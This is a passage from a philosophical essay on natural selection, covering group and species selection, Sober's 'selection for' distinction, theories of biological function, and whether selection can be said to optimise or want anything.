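The Frodo gene fails because everyone faces the same disaster and benefits from the same rescue. Suppose instead that the 1,000 animals live in ten valleys, 100 in each, with all ten carriers in one valley and a different flood threatening each. One carrier dies to save its neighbours, and all the animals in the other nine valleys drown. The gene's share within its own valley falls from 10 per cent to about 9, but its share of the whole species rises from 1 per cent to about 9. If the survivors' descendants then resettle the other valleys, the gene has done very well.

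The groups must largely keep to themselves for this to work. If animals often move between valleys, carriers soon live among many animals that have gained from the sacrifice but lack the gene. New groups must also come from surviving ones, and the advantage of groups with the gene over groups without it must outweigh what the gene loses within each group. It helps if whole groups die out often. These conditions are hard to meet for large animals, which live a long time and are few in number.

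Group selection is more likely to work in viruses, because each infected host contains a separate population, usually founded by a small number of viruses. Yudkowsky gives them as a good real example. Within a host, selection favours the viruses that copy fastest, but viruses that kill their host too soon infect fewer new hosts.

Policing may also prevent cheats from profiting. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024), a review of cooperation in *Myxococcus*, describes experiments in which a cooperating strain evolved to suppress cheats after long exposure to them, perhaps by producing an inhibiting substance. In another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators produce cyanide, which the cheats cannot break down. With this kind of policing, natural selection within the population no longer favours the cheats. Animal bodies depend on something similar. A cancer cell multiplies faster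 than its neighbours for a while, and Yudkowsky argues that multicellular bodies can exist only because they have strong mechanisms to prevent their own cells from evolving.

The nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes, provides some of the best evidence of selection between species. Many of its species have flowers with both male and female parts but reject their own pollen, a trait called self-incompatibility. Losing this trait can help an individual plant by letting it reproduce without a partner, and nightshade species have lost it many times. They have apparently never regained it, so its persistence in many species needs an explanation.

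Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility*, explain why it has not. They found that self-incompatible species diversify significantly faster than the others, where the rate of diversification is the rate at which species split minus the rate at which they die out. This is dynamic stability again, with species taking the place of molecules. A simple model shows what it takes to preserve a trait that species can lose but not regain. In the long run,

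share of species without the trait = rate of loss / advantage in diversification,

as long as the rate of loss is the smaller of the two. In an invented example, self-incompatible species diversify faster by 0.10 per million years, and 4 per cent of them lose the trait in that time. The share without it settles at 40 per cent. If 12 per cent lost the trait every million years, it would eventually disappear altogether, despite the faster diversification.

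The evidence is statistical, and something else about self-incompatible species might explain their success. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, tested this by fitting 29 models to an evolutionary tree with data on 651 nightshade species. Some of the models included a hidden trait, because in simpler models the effects of an unmeasured trait can easily be mistaken for those of a measured one. The best explanation combined self-incompatibility with an unknown factor, and it explained the data better than the number of chromosome sets, a rival explanation. They also cite similar results on breeding systems from the primrose and evening primrose families. Goldberg's finding has therefore held up reasonably well, although self-incompatibility is probably not the only cause.

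The claim that sex persists because asexual lineages die out sooner has the same structure but faces a harder problem. An asexual female can produce only daughters, all of which can bear young, while half of a sexual female's offspring are typically sons. Other things being equal, an asexual variant would therefore double its share in each generation while rare. A lower risk of extinction that made a difference only after 100,000 years would come far too late to stop it. Toman and Flegr accept that selection between species is too weak to directly overcome selection within them.

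They suggest that some lineages happened to have safeguards that made sex very difficult to lose. In mammals, certain genes work only if they come from the father and others only if they come from the mother, which makes it hard for a female to produce young alone. In pines and their relatives, embryos need certain cell structures from the pollen. These features evolved for other reasons or as side effects, but the lineages that had them would have kept sex while others lost it and died out. Even if safeguards were rare at first, eventually only lineages with them would remain. In the nightshade formula, a safeguard lowers the rate of loss, so a modest advantage between lineages is enough to maintain sex.

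It is less clear why sexual lineages should last longer. One theory is that sex slows a species' adaptation, which keeps it from adapting too closely to temporary conditions. Flegr and Ponížil (2018), in *On the importance of being stable*, tested part of this theory by simulating two species in a fluctuating climate. One could adapt fully to the current temperature, while the other was penalised for departing from its original state and so adapted only about 60 per cent of the way. The researchers ran the simulation 300 times for each combination of fluctuation size and speed, and recorded which species died out first.

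The more adaptable species was fitter and had a larger population most of the time. But it tended to die out first when the changes were rapid or moderate in size, because a sudden reversal could leave it adapted to the wrong conditions. The less adaptable species tended to die out first when the changes were large and slow. Both species in the model were asexual, so Flegr and Ponížil showed that slow adaptation can be an advantage, but not that this is why sex persists.

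Yudkowsky imagines a gene for copying DNA perfectly, which spreads because most mutations are harmful. The species then stops producing new variants, so it can't adapt to an ice age and dies out. This is compatible with the simulation, because an ice age is a large and relatively slow change. Whether adaptability helps a species last depends on how its surroundings change.

Yudkowsky also says that nobody has found a complex adaptation that makes sense only as a way to preserve a species. The nightshades' system for rejecting pollen is consistent with this, because it is very old and species selection seems only to have kept it common. An extinction that removes half of the species in a family supplies at most one bit of selection and may take millions of years, so selection between species would be an extremely slow way to build such a system.

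## Finding out which property was selected for

Self-incompatible nightshades may owe part of their success to some other trait that tends to accompany self-incompatibility. The same doubt can arise about almost any result of selection, because selection keeps or loses whole things, each with many properties. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with a toy tube that contains balls and is divided by discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Each size of ball has its own colour, and the smallest are green.

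The balls at the bottom are therefore both small and green. In Sober's terms, there was selection of small balls and of green balls, but selection for smallness only, because the balls fell through because they were small. Sober (2010) defines "selection for" in the same way for living things in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population.

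Price's equation cannot make this distinction. Suppose that all the hard rocks on the hillside are dark and all the soft ones are pale. Hardness had a covariance of 0.10 with survival over the first century, so darkness did too, although a rock's colour does nothing to protect it. Sober's later book, *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory*, likewise points out that two traits found in exactly the same organisms must have equal fitness, even if only one of them helps.

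### Changing one property at a time

To find the cause, we can change one property and hold the other fixed. If we painted some small balls red and some large balls green, the small red balls would still fall through and the large green ones would not.

Biologists can run similar tests on living things. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. An experimenter could muffle the noise in some animals, and in others stop the heart from pumping while letting it thump. It is fairly obvious that the animals with muffled hearts would do better. For two genes that always occur together, Sober suggests disabling one, then the other, and then both. Disabling both matters because one gene can compensate for the loss of the other, as in this invented example.

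| Genes disabled | Animals that survive the winter |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| First only | 80% |
| Second only | 80% |
| Both | 20% |

An experimenter who disabled only one gene at a time would wrongly conclude that neither of them mattered.

If two properties usually but not always go together, statistics can help show which one was selected for. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses Ulrika Candolin's 2004 laboratory study of water boatmen. Males of these insects have a broad, claw-like segment, called a pala, on each front leg. When males competed directly for females, a large body helped a male to mate and large palae hindered him. But large males tended to have large palae, and overall, males with large palae mated about as often as the others.

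Biologists use two measures to describe this. A selection differential records how a trait goes with success overall. A selection gradient estimates the trait's own effect when the other measured traits stay the same. If both traits are in standard units,

differential for palae = gradient for palae + correlation × gradient for body size.

Suppose the gradient is −0.4 for palae and 0.5 for body size, and the correlation between the traits is 0.8. The differential for palae is then −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. Selection for large bodies offsets the selection against large palae, so there is no net selection of males with small palae.

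The method fails if the correlation is exactly one, as it is between size and colour in the toy. The differential is then the sum of the two gradients. A differential of 0.1 could come from gradients of 0.5 and −0.4, or of 0.1 and zero, and no further observation would distinguish these cases. Someone would have to separate the traits by experiment.

Selection for a trait can also leave a population unchanged. Sober imagined a population with two types, one better at avoiding predators and the other better at resisting disease. If the first has a 90 per cent chance of escaping predators and a 60 per cent chance of surviving disease, and the second has the reverse, then 54 per cent of each type will survive. Their shares stay the same, although the predators and the disease both kill selectively. Jeler uses the case to argue against definitions of natural selection that require a difference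 in overall fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Darwin used natural selection to explain why some plants keep two forms of flower, so he would probably have agreed.

Changing one property at a time can still mislead when the property has two opposite effects. In Candolin's study of water boatmen, large palae hindered males against their rivals but attracted females. If these effects had cancelled out exactly, changing the size of a male's palae would not have changed his overall success. Candolin could detect both effects because she studied competition and female choice separately. Jeler recommends counting a trait as under selection if it contributes to success by some route, even when another route cancels the benefit.

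Experiments on living organisms also may not show which property was selected for in the past. If sex began as a way to repair DNA, a study of what sex does for a modern species might not reveal that origin. Some properties cannot be separated by any experiment. Changing a ball's diameter always changes its circumference, so no experiment could show which of the two the toy selected for. This doesn't matter, because the two can never lead to different results.

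### Fodor's argument that selection cannot tell properties apart

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought the difficulty went much deeper. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they argued that if exactly the same organisms in a population have two traits, there cannot be natural selection for one and not the other. Sober sets out their argument in four premises, which in simplified form are:

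- If there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping, then some claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that pumping would have spread even without the noise.
- These claims can be true only if natural selection has a mind or there are laws about selection for traits.
- Natural selection has no mind.
- There are no laws about selection for traits.

Fodor's argument involves minds because of a peculiarity of the phrase "selection for", as Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, which answers an earlier version of the argument. Philosophers call a phrase opaque if a true sentence containing it can become false when you replace one description of a thing with another description of the same thing. "Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta" is true, but "Oedipus wanted to marry his mother" is false, even though Jocasta was his mother. Wanting is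 opaque because people want things under some descriptions and not others. "Selection for" is opaque too, and Fodor concluded that only a mind or a law could make a sentence like "There was selection for pumping blood" true.

But ordinary statements about causes are opaque in much the same way. The ball fell through because it was small, not because it was green, even though the small balls were the green ones. Nobody thinks this requires the tube to have a mind. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted Sober's description of the toy, because the toy's structure determines which property made the balls fall. They denied that anything comparable is true of natural selection, where the causes lie in the organism's surroundings. This is hard to believe. A thick coat helps a bear survive the cold because it slows heat loss, whatever else is true of the bear, and the physics of heat determines this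 as firmly as the sizes of the holes determine which balls fall.

Sober accepts that natural selection is mindless and that claims about selection for a trait imply claims about what would have happened. He rejects the rest of the argument, using the sex ratio as his example. If males are in the majority, there will be selection for producing daughters, provided that mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, among other conditions. This follows mathematically from the conditions, so whether it counts as a law depends on whether laws have to be empirical. If they don't, there are laws about selection for traits. If they do, claims about what would have happened can be true without laws, because this model supports them.

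Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there are no such laws, because a trait's usefulness depends so heavily on context. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon, the stars and everything else, yet there is still a law of gravity.

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher reviewed the book for the *Boston Review* in 2010. According to Sober, they were among several critics who took its argument to imply that science can never separate causes from mere correlations. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said that this was not their view. They pointed out that if whisky with ice makes people tipsy, one can find out which ingredient is responsible by serving each without the other. They also accepted that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes an animal to reproduce more, and denied only that natural selection could be sensitive to the difference.

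That concession seems to defeat the argument. Selection for a trait means that the trait causes greater success, so natural selection needs no separate mechanism for identifying which trait is responsible. A review in Prospect, *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini*, explains why the argument can nevertheless look convincing. When a helpful trait and a useless one are tightly linked, selection has to keep or remove them together, and in that sense it cannot distinguish them. The traits still differ, because helpful traits tend to spread in general, while useless ones spread only when they happen to be linked to something helpful.

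In a later exchange with Sober, Fodor denied that the book had claimed there could be no selection for one of two such traits. He said its main thesis was that there could be no theory of selection for traits. The book compares being an adaptation to being rich, because people get rich in so many ways that little can be said about what they all have in common. Sober thinks this overlooks many narrower theories. Biologists have no single theory of everything that helps organisms reproduce, but they have good theories of sex ratios, of how animals search for food and of cooperation.

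### Targets that have never come apart

Experiments can separate the effects of pumping and thumping, but this is harder for the rival targets in the reply to Grace. They included copies in DNA, copies in anything that does the job of DNA, and existence in general. Viruses such as Qβ evolve with genes made of RNA, which counts against DNA alone as the target of all selection. But our ancestors have used DNA for billions of years, so in their case the first two targets have always gone together, like smallness and greenness in the toy.

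The targets would diverge if people had descendants without DNA. Yudkowsky imagined parents who would let someone replace their child's DNA with another material if this made the child healthier, cleverer and happier. One of Grace's readers went further and asserted that evolution would favour a person swapping all their genes for better ones at a clinic, even if the person would rather not. But no such case has arisen, so the history of life does not support the assertion.

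With the toy, "selection for smallness" and "selection for greenness" lead to different predictions about which repainted balls will reach the bottom. A similar experiment on organisms would not settle which property was selected for. A laboratory could build an organism with some other genetic material and see whether it spread. If it did, that would show that selection can favour organisms without DNA, but not whether their spread was a success or a failure by the standard that had applied to our ancestors. People who disagree about the target may expect exactly the same organisms to spread and disagree only about how to score the result.

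Grace chooses existence as the target because she thinks natural selection, in its broadest and truest sense, selects for it. Existence does cover cases that narrower targets leave out, but only because any outcome would satisfy it, just as any outcome would fit the truism that lasting things accumulate. Its breadth is therefore a poor reason to think existence is what selection made human beings for.

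The remaining option is to follow the reply's advice and choose the target that suits the question. A geneticist who wants to predict how common a gene will be in ten generations should count copies in DNA. Someone worried about human extinction should ask whether there will be any people, whatever their genes are made of. The reply was written with the training of artificial intelligence in mind, and for that purpose its author would choose the target that most resembles what programmers will reward. In the author's view, none of the targets resembles it closely, and the reply concludes only that a learning process can produce something that does not want what the process rewarded.

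There is a fact about which traits caused our ancestors to leave descendants, even if it is sometimes impossible to recover. But that fact does not determine which measure of success to use in a future where two measures diverge for the first time. A person who wanted copies in DNA could say whether a chemical substitute would do just as well, but natural selection has no mind, so it has no preference that could settle the question. Fodor was wrong about the causes of past selection, but he would have had a better case if he had applied his argument to which measure of success is selection's target.

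### Whether fitness is a target or a measure

Kaj Sotala, who writes about artificial intelligence and psychology, thinks it is a mistake to treat genetic fitness as the target of selection. He argues that fitness measures the strength of selection, while selection is for whatever traits are useful in the organism's present environment, which includes other members of its species. Suppose mice with dark fur are harder for owls to see on black lava, and mice with pale fur are harder to see on sand. There is then selection for dark fur on the lava and for pale fur on the sand. Saying that there is also selection for fitness in both places does not identify any further property that helps a mouse hide.

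*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives some support to this view. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can measure the intensity of selection. This is why, it argues, one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Sober's test also gives the view some support. Nobody can change a mouse's fitness without changing something else, such as its fur or the ground it lives on, so fitness is not another trait to test against the others.

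There is still a reasonable case for calling fitness a target. If the mice moved from the sand to the lava, selection would start to favour dark fur. Someone who thought the target was pale fur would not predict this, but someone who thought it was fitness would expect whichever colour helped mice leave more descendants to spread. Only fitness describes what selection favours on the sand, on the lava and in every other habitat. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* proposes treating inclusive relative fitness as an optimisation target in sexually reproducing species, though its author expects biologists to find the suggestion trivial.

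They would have some reason to. Knowing that the fitter colour will spread is not much use until one knows which colour is fitter. Fitness is also an odd target, because selecting for it need not raise a population's average fitness, as the spread of the cheats showed. Average relative fitness cannot rise at all, since it is always exactly one.

Calling fitness the target is therefore harmless as a summary of what selection favours across many environments. Sotala's wording is safer for describing what selection has put into a particular kind of animal. The mice on the sand have genes for pale fur, which will not turn into genes for dark fur when the mice reach the lava.

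### What a rock's hardness is for

Biologists who know that hearts were selected for pumping blood usually go on to say that pumping blood is the heart's function. Many philosophers defend this step with the selected-effects account, according to which a trait's function is, roughly, whatever it was selected for doing. Larry Wright proposed a forerunner of the account in 1973, and Ruth Millikan developed it in a 1984 book.

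Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, explains the appeal of the selected effects theory. It distinguishes functions from lucky accidents. Noses help people breathe and also hold up their glasses, but only breathing is a function. The theory also makes sense of using a trait's function to explain why the trait exists. If zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies from earlier zebras, the explanation cites a past effect of stripes, so no effect has to come before its cause. Finally, the theory allows for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function because that depends on the history of arms, not on what this arm can do now.

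Millikan's version applies only to things that reproduce or are copied. Garson thinks this restriction is arbitrary. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more than others in a population, or simply to last longer. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do not have offspring, but some synapses in a developing brain last longer than others because of what they do. Garson thinks that this can give them functions that did not come from evolution. He would say much the same about trial-and-error learning. If a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, the habit of crying that way can outlast the alternatives and so acquire a function.

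That sounds like persistence selection, and it faces an objection that the philosopher Justine Kingsbury raised in 2008. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist erosion. If lasting longer is enough to give a trait a function, then the function of a rock's hardness is to resist erosion, and a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

Garson first answered that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that rocks on a beach do not do this. Critics soon pointed out that when waves rub rocks together in a pile by the shore, the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson replied that each member of a population has to interact with many others, not just its neighbours. The critics then suggested a rockfall and a stone-polishing machine, in which every stone can knock against many others.

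Garson (2024) therefore revised the definition in *Functions and Populations* so that the members of a population must be of the same type and affect each other's chances through their use of a common resource. Two mice running for the same piece of food meet this condition, because whatever one eats is unavailable to the other. Cooperation also counts, as when animals help each other reach a pool of water. Stones in a polishing machine damage each other but do not use up or share anything they need, so their hardness has no function.

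The revised definition gives the answer Garson wants for ordinary rocks, but it also seems to exclude some living things. In *Function, persistence, and selection*, Bourrat (2021) mentions an example of Sober's with two plants at the edge of a desert, one of which withstands drought better. Suppose all the plants in such a place grow too far apart to affect each other's water or other resources. Those with waxy leaves survive and the others die, generation after generation, until all the plants have waxy leaves. Saving water is surely a function of the wax. But on Garson's definition these plants are not a population, so this history could not have given the wax that function.

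The definition may also give functions to some of the rocks it was meant to exclude. On a beach with a few sheltered hollows, each big enough for one pebble, round pebbles might roll in more easily, keep other pebbles out and last much longer as a result. The hollows seem to be a common resource, and if they are, a pebble's roundness has the function of getting it into a hollow. Garson could reply that pebbles do not really use the hollows. But a crab that sheltered in one would be using it, so the reply seems to depend on the difference between living and non-living things, which the definition was supposed to explain.

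Bourrat accepts that resisting erosion is a function of a rock's hardness, though an uninteresting one. He suggests that functions come in degrees, and that Price's equation could help to measure them, since he expects persistence alone to produce much less change than reproduction does. But persistence sometimes produces more. In the earlier example, the share of hard rocks rose from 50 per cent to 64 in a century. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage, in a species with 20-year generations, would rise from 50 per cent to only about 54 in the same time. The gene is more interesting because other improvements can build on it once it has spread. A measure of function that ranked hearts above rocks would have to account for this, which the amount of change in one period does not.

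Restricting functions to things that reproduce would not solve the problem either. Garson points out that some clay crystals can probably undergo a simple form of natural selection, and that a crystal that fails to split in two is not malfunctioning. So Millikan's account also faces a version of the rock objection.

The trouble may lie in the idea of malfunction itself. It is reasonable to say that a rock is still on the beach because it is hard, and this explains its presence in the same way that deterring flies explains the zebra's stripes. But it sounds absurd to say that the rock was supposed to resist erosion, or that it malfunctioned by crumbling. If a history of selection were enough to establish what a heart is supposed to do, it should be enough for rocks and crystals too.

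Garson's theory also allows one thing to have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved because it led animals to things such as food and sex. But an individual's reward system can also acquire the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of food and sex, if learning reinforces that behaviour. Garson finds this consequence interesting, and notes that the traditional account allows conflicts too, since selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals. Someone who says what a trait is for may therefore also have to say which selection process they mean.

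## Deciding whether a selection process can be said to want anything

A biologist can say that hearts are for pumping blood without supposing that natural selection wanted anything to happen. Whether a selection process can want something depends on how much the word demands. Roughly from weakest to strongest, it could mean that:

- the process tends to lead to a certain outcome
- it still leads there after something disturbs it
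- it makes some quantity as large or as small as possible
- something in it represents the outcome, and the representation guides what it does

The last sense is the ordinary one, and western scrub jays, which hide food for later, seem to want things in that sense. In an experiment that Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007, jays spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they got none. When the researchers gave them nuts one evening, the jays hid more of them in the compartment where they had got no breakfast, as if preparing for a hungry morning there. The table compares a jay with three mindless processes.

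| | Tends towards an outcome | Gets there after a disturbance | Maximises or minimises something | Represents the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone rolling in a valley | Yes | Yes, within the valley | Yes, its energy | No |
| Sieve | Yes | Partly | Yes, the number of small grains below the mesh | No |
| Selection among genes | Often | Sometimes | Only under special conditions | No |
| Jay hiding food | Yes | Yes, sometimes by a new route | Roughly, at best | Probably |

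The order is only rough. Friction drains a rolling stone's energy until it reaches a local minimum, so the stone passes the third test more clearly than natural selection does.

### Getting there despite disturbances

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of optimisation on the second sense. Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414. Changing the guess to −3 would send it to the other square root, −1.414, because −3 is outside the basin of attraction for 1.414. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it stays in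 its new orbit after a push.

A rock on a beach does not qualify either, although it may last for thousands of years. Its molecules hold it together, but if it breaks it does not re-form. So persisting is not enough for wanting, even in this modest sense. A tree does qualify, because it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. The universe is moving towards heat death, but nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are already close to that state, so it is not the small target that the definition requires. Flint concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

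A sieve passes the test in only one direction. If someone puts a small grain back on top, it falls through again, but a large grain dropped underneath stays there.

Natural selection sometimes passes this test. If a disease kills most of the males in a population, selection pushes the sex ratio back towards equality. But it cannot restore a variant that has died out unless mutation produces it again, and it doesn't pull a dwindling species back towards safety, as the spread of the cheats showed. Grace's suggestion that selection's goal for us is existence therefore does badly on this test, at least for natural selection in the standard sense.

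Flint also asks how easily one could give a system a different target. If a robot is programmed to push a ball to the bottom of a valley, changing a few cells of its memory could make it push the ball to the top instead. No change that small would redirect a ball rolling by itself. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. Selection on the colour of mice has no internal part that corresponds to the robot's memory cells, so redirecting it would mean changing the mice's surroundings, for example by moving them from sand to lava.

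### How small the target is

Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how improbable the result is. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst by the standards of the process in question, then counts those at least as good as the one that occurred:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

The arithmetic is the same as for a filter, but the measure also requires a ranking.

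Daniel Filan objected that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it keeps water in a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise be. Flint's definition excludes the cap, since water that gets out does not go back in. Filan also asked whether a man's liver is optimising for money, since he could not earn any without it. Flint replied that the man and the economy around him form an optimising system, and that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

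The ranking is a bigger problem. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so anyone who may choose the target afterwards can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal has to shorten the description of what happens. Describing the coin's "goal" takes 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, so it shortens nothing. A goal inferred from some of the evidence has to predict the rest.

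Sometimes no consistent ranking exists. In *Optimization*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky notes that one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and he denies that selection is optimising anything as it cycles through them. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a real case in 1996 among male side-blotched lizards, which have orange, blue or yellow throats. Aggressive orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones. Each type does well when the type it beats is common.

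A reader of the essay pointed out that cycling between options is not always a sign of inconsistency. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours will not choose the same thing each time, because each choice satisfies a need and makes it less urgent. In the lizards, however, only the numbers of each type carry over from one stage to the next, and those numbers explain the cycle without any reference to a goal.

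Even with a ranking of outcomes, we need to know how likely each outcome would have been without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, assumes a default probability for each outcome. It is hard to say what the default should be for the whole history of life. Using a random arrangement of atoms would credit selection with the effects of chemistry, while using a population that evolves without selection would assume that organisms already exist.

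### Whether selection maximises anything

In the simplest case, selection does raise average fitness. If offspring are exactly like their parents and each type's fitness stays the same, one can put fitness itself into Price's equation as the trait, which gives

rise in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness.

In the earlier example, half of the taipans left three young each and half left two. The average was 2.5 and the variance 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1. It did, because 60 per cent of the next generation were strong snakes, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6.

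In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a more general result, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that one can predict by adding up the average effects of an organism's genes. Average fitness can fall, as it did when the cheats spread and in a case Fisher himself had constructed, although the theorem seems to imply that it never does, since a variance cannot be negative.

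Price reconciled these facts in 1972. On his reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that would have occurred if each gene's average effect had stayed the same. When half the members of the invented population were cheating, this part was a rise of about 0.002 offspring. But the extra cheats also harmed everyone, so the actual average fell by about 0.007.

Some theorists regard the partial change as selection's contribution and attribute the rest to other causes. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, rejects this because selection changes how common genes are, which often changes their effects. Okasha had suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that a gene's "environment" would then have to include all the other genes in the population, and selection often cannot act without changing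 those.

Sex causes a separate difficulty, because it breaks up successful combinations of genes. Suppose that animals carry one copy of each of two genes, and that the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1 while Ab and aB have 0.5. If half the population is AB, half is ab, and they mate at random, half of the couples will be mixed. If the genes also assort independently, half of the mixed couples' young will be Ab or aB. These make up a quarter of all the young, so average fitness drops from 1 to 0.875. Mixing alone causes this drop, since the parents were all equally fit. But in 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness fell as the population evolved, and the population settled far from any fitness peak.

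The sickle-cell gene is a problem for the idea that selection maximises something for individuals instead of for populations. Ecologists often assume that each organism does the best it can given what others are doing, which is compatible with a poor average for everyone. But one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose that people with one copy always survive to have children, that 90 per cent of those with none do, and that 20 per cent of those with two do. The gene settles at a frequency of one in nine. Only about 20 per cent of children have the best combination, because two parents who have it pass it on to only half of their children.

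The biologist Peter Hammerstein argued in 1996 that such arrangements are temporary. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that may make several stops, each dictated by genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where every organism is doing its best. A mutation that protected against malaria without also causing disease would move the population on from its current stop. Birch accepts that a population can reach the final stop, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur. He thinks it may be a mistake to look for a universal law of maximisation, and recommends showing for particular traits that the necessary conditions held.

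Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Populations climb towards higher fitness only under particular conditions, and even then not usually by the steepest route. He argues that it is misleading to treat natural selection as if it chose with a goal in mind, and that Fisher's theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimises.

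Biologists still have good reasons to talk about optimal traits. Gardner (2019) argues that a trait can be optimal only in relation to an agent with a goal, because the optimum is whatever best achieves that goal. He adds that people easily solve some logical problems when they are about agents, but struggle with the same problems in abstract form. These arguments are a good defence of imagining an organism with a goal, but they do not show that selection has one or that the organism has reached its optimum.

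### Trying things out and thinking ahead

A selection process can find very good solutions without representing a goal. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation that people often confuse. Selection tries out many options and gets feedback on each. A filter does this once, while natural selection does it repeatedly. Control gets only one attempt, as when a heat-seeking missile corrects its course as it flies. A thermostat and a plant are also controllers, and neither needs to consider alternatives. A chess program combines the two, because it has to play a single game well but searches many possible moves before making each one.

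A chess program can reject a bad move without playing it, but natural selection removes a bad design only when a living animal that has it dies or fails to breed. This is the difference that matters most for the fourth sense of "wants". A planner represents its options before acting, so a result that has not happened yet can influence what it does.

Demski is not satisfied with any of his attempts to define the boundary between selection and control precisely. One attempt is based on whether only the final result matters, as in selection, or every step does, as in control. He thinks natural selection is obviously selection, but by this definition it looks more like control, since it has no final result and carries out its trials in the real world.

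In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, Raymond Douglas makes a related distinction between results that come from keeping what worked and results that come from forecasting what will work. Bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic are a selective case, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure computer is a predictive one. People tend to see prediction everywhere, and Douglas warns that this leads to several mistakes. They expect the products of selection to cope with new conditions as well as a planner would. They assume that someone intended the result. When they see no sign of anyone thinking, they may also underestimate how much searching has taken place. For example, generations of trial and error may have given a food-preparation custom a benefit that none of the cooks can explain.

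Several readers doubted that the line between selection and prediction is clear. One suggested that prediction is itself selection among hypotheses in the head. Another asked where gradient descent belongs. This is the standard method of training neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Douglas counts it as selective, but it doesn't choose among a population of candidates. A reader replied that it is much like natural selection because both take small local steps with little or no foresight. Each process can also contain the other. For example, someone may predict that a contest will produce good art, and the contest then selects among entries by artists who tried to predict what would win.

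Douglas accepts that many cases are mixtures. The doubts make it harder to classify brains and neural networks, but they give little reason to place natural selection closer to planning. Selection can produce animals that forecast, such as jays, but it does not use their forecasts to decide which genes to keep. Their genes become more common only if the forecasts actually help them leave descendants.

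### Mother Nature's reasons

Some philosophers think it is useful to treat natural selection as an agent even though it is not one. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. He took this stance towards natural selection, which he called Mother Nature. One of his examples was a ground-nesting bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, so that the predator follows the bird and misses the chicks. The bird does not work this out, but there is a reason for the trick. Dennett asked who had recognised that reason, and answered, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

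Christopher von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that this stance assumes more than we need to explain natural selection. Beliefs are useful in explanations partly because they can be false. For example, a driver who wanted to stop but didn't may have mistaken the clutch for the brake. We don't explain the results of natural selection this way. Keen eyesight might fail to spread in a small population if lightning struck the keen-sighted animals, but in a large population over many generations it will spread if it helps them reproduce. The explanation is no better if we add that Mother Nature believed keen eyesight would help.

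Von Bülow proposes a more modest "selection stance", which treats a process as persistently keeping things that have more of some quality, together with whatever promotes that quality. Sieving sand is a simple example. Natural selection is a more interesting one because many different abilities can promote reproduction. Good eyes help in daylight but may do more harm than good in a dark cave, so under the same stance we should expect cave animals to have poor eyes or none. Von Bülow admits that working out which abilities will help still requires thinking about what organisms can do and sometimes what they want. For example, the broken-wing trick makes sense only because the predator wants to eat the bird.

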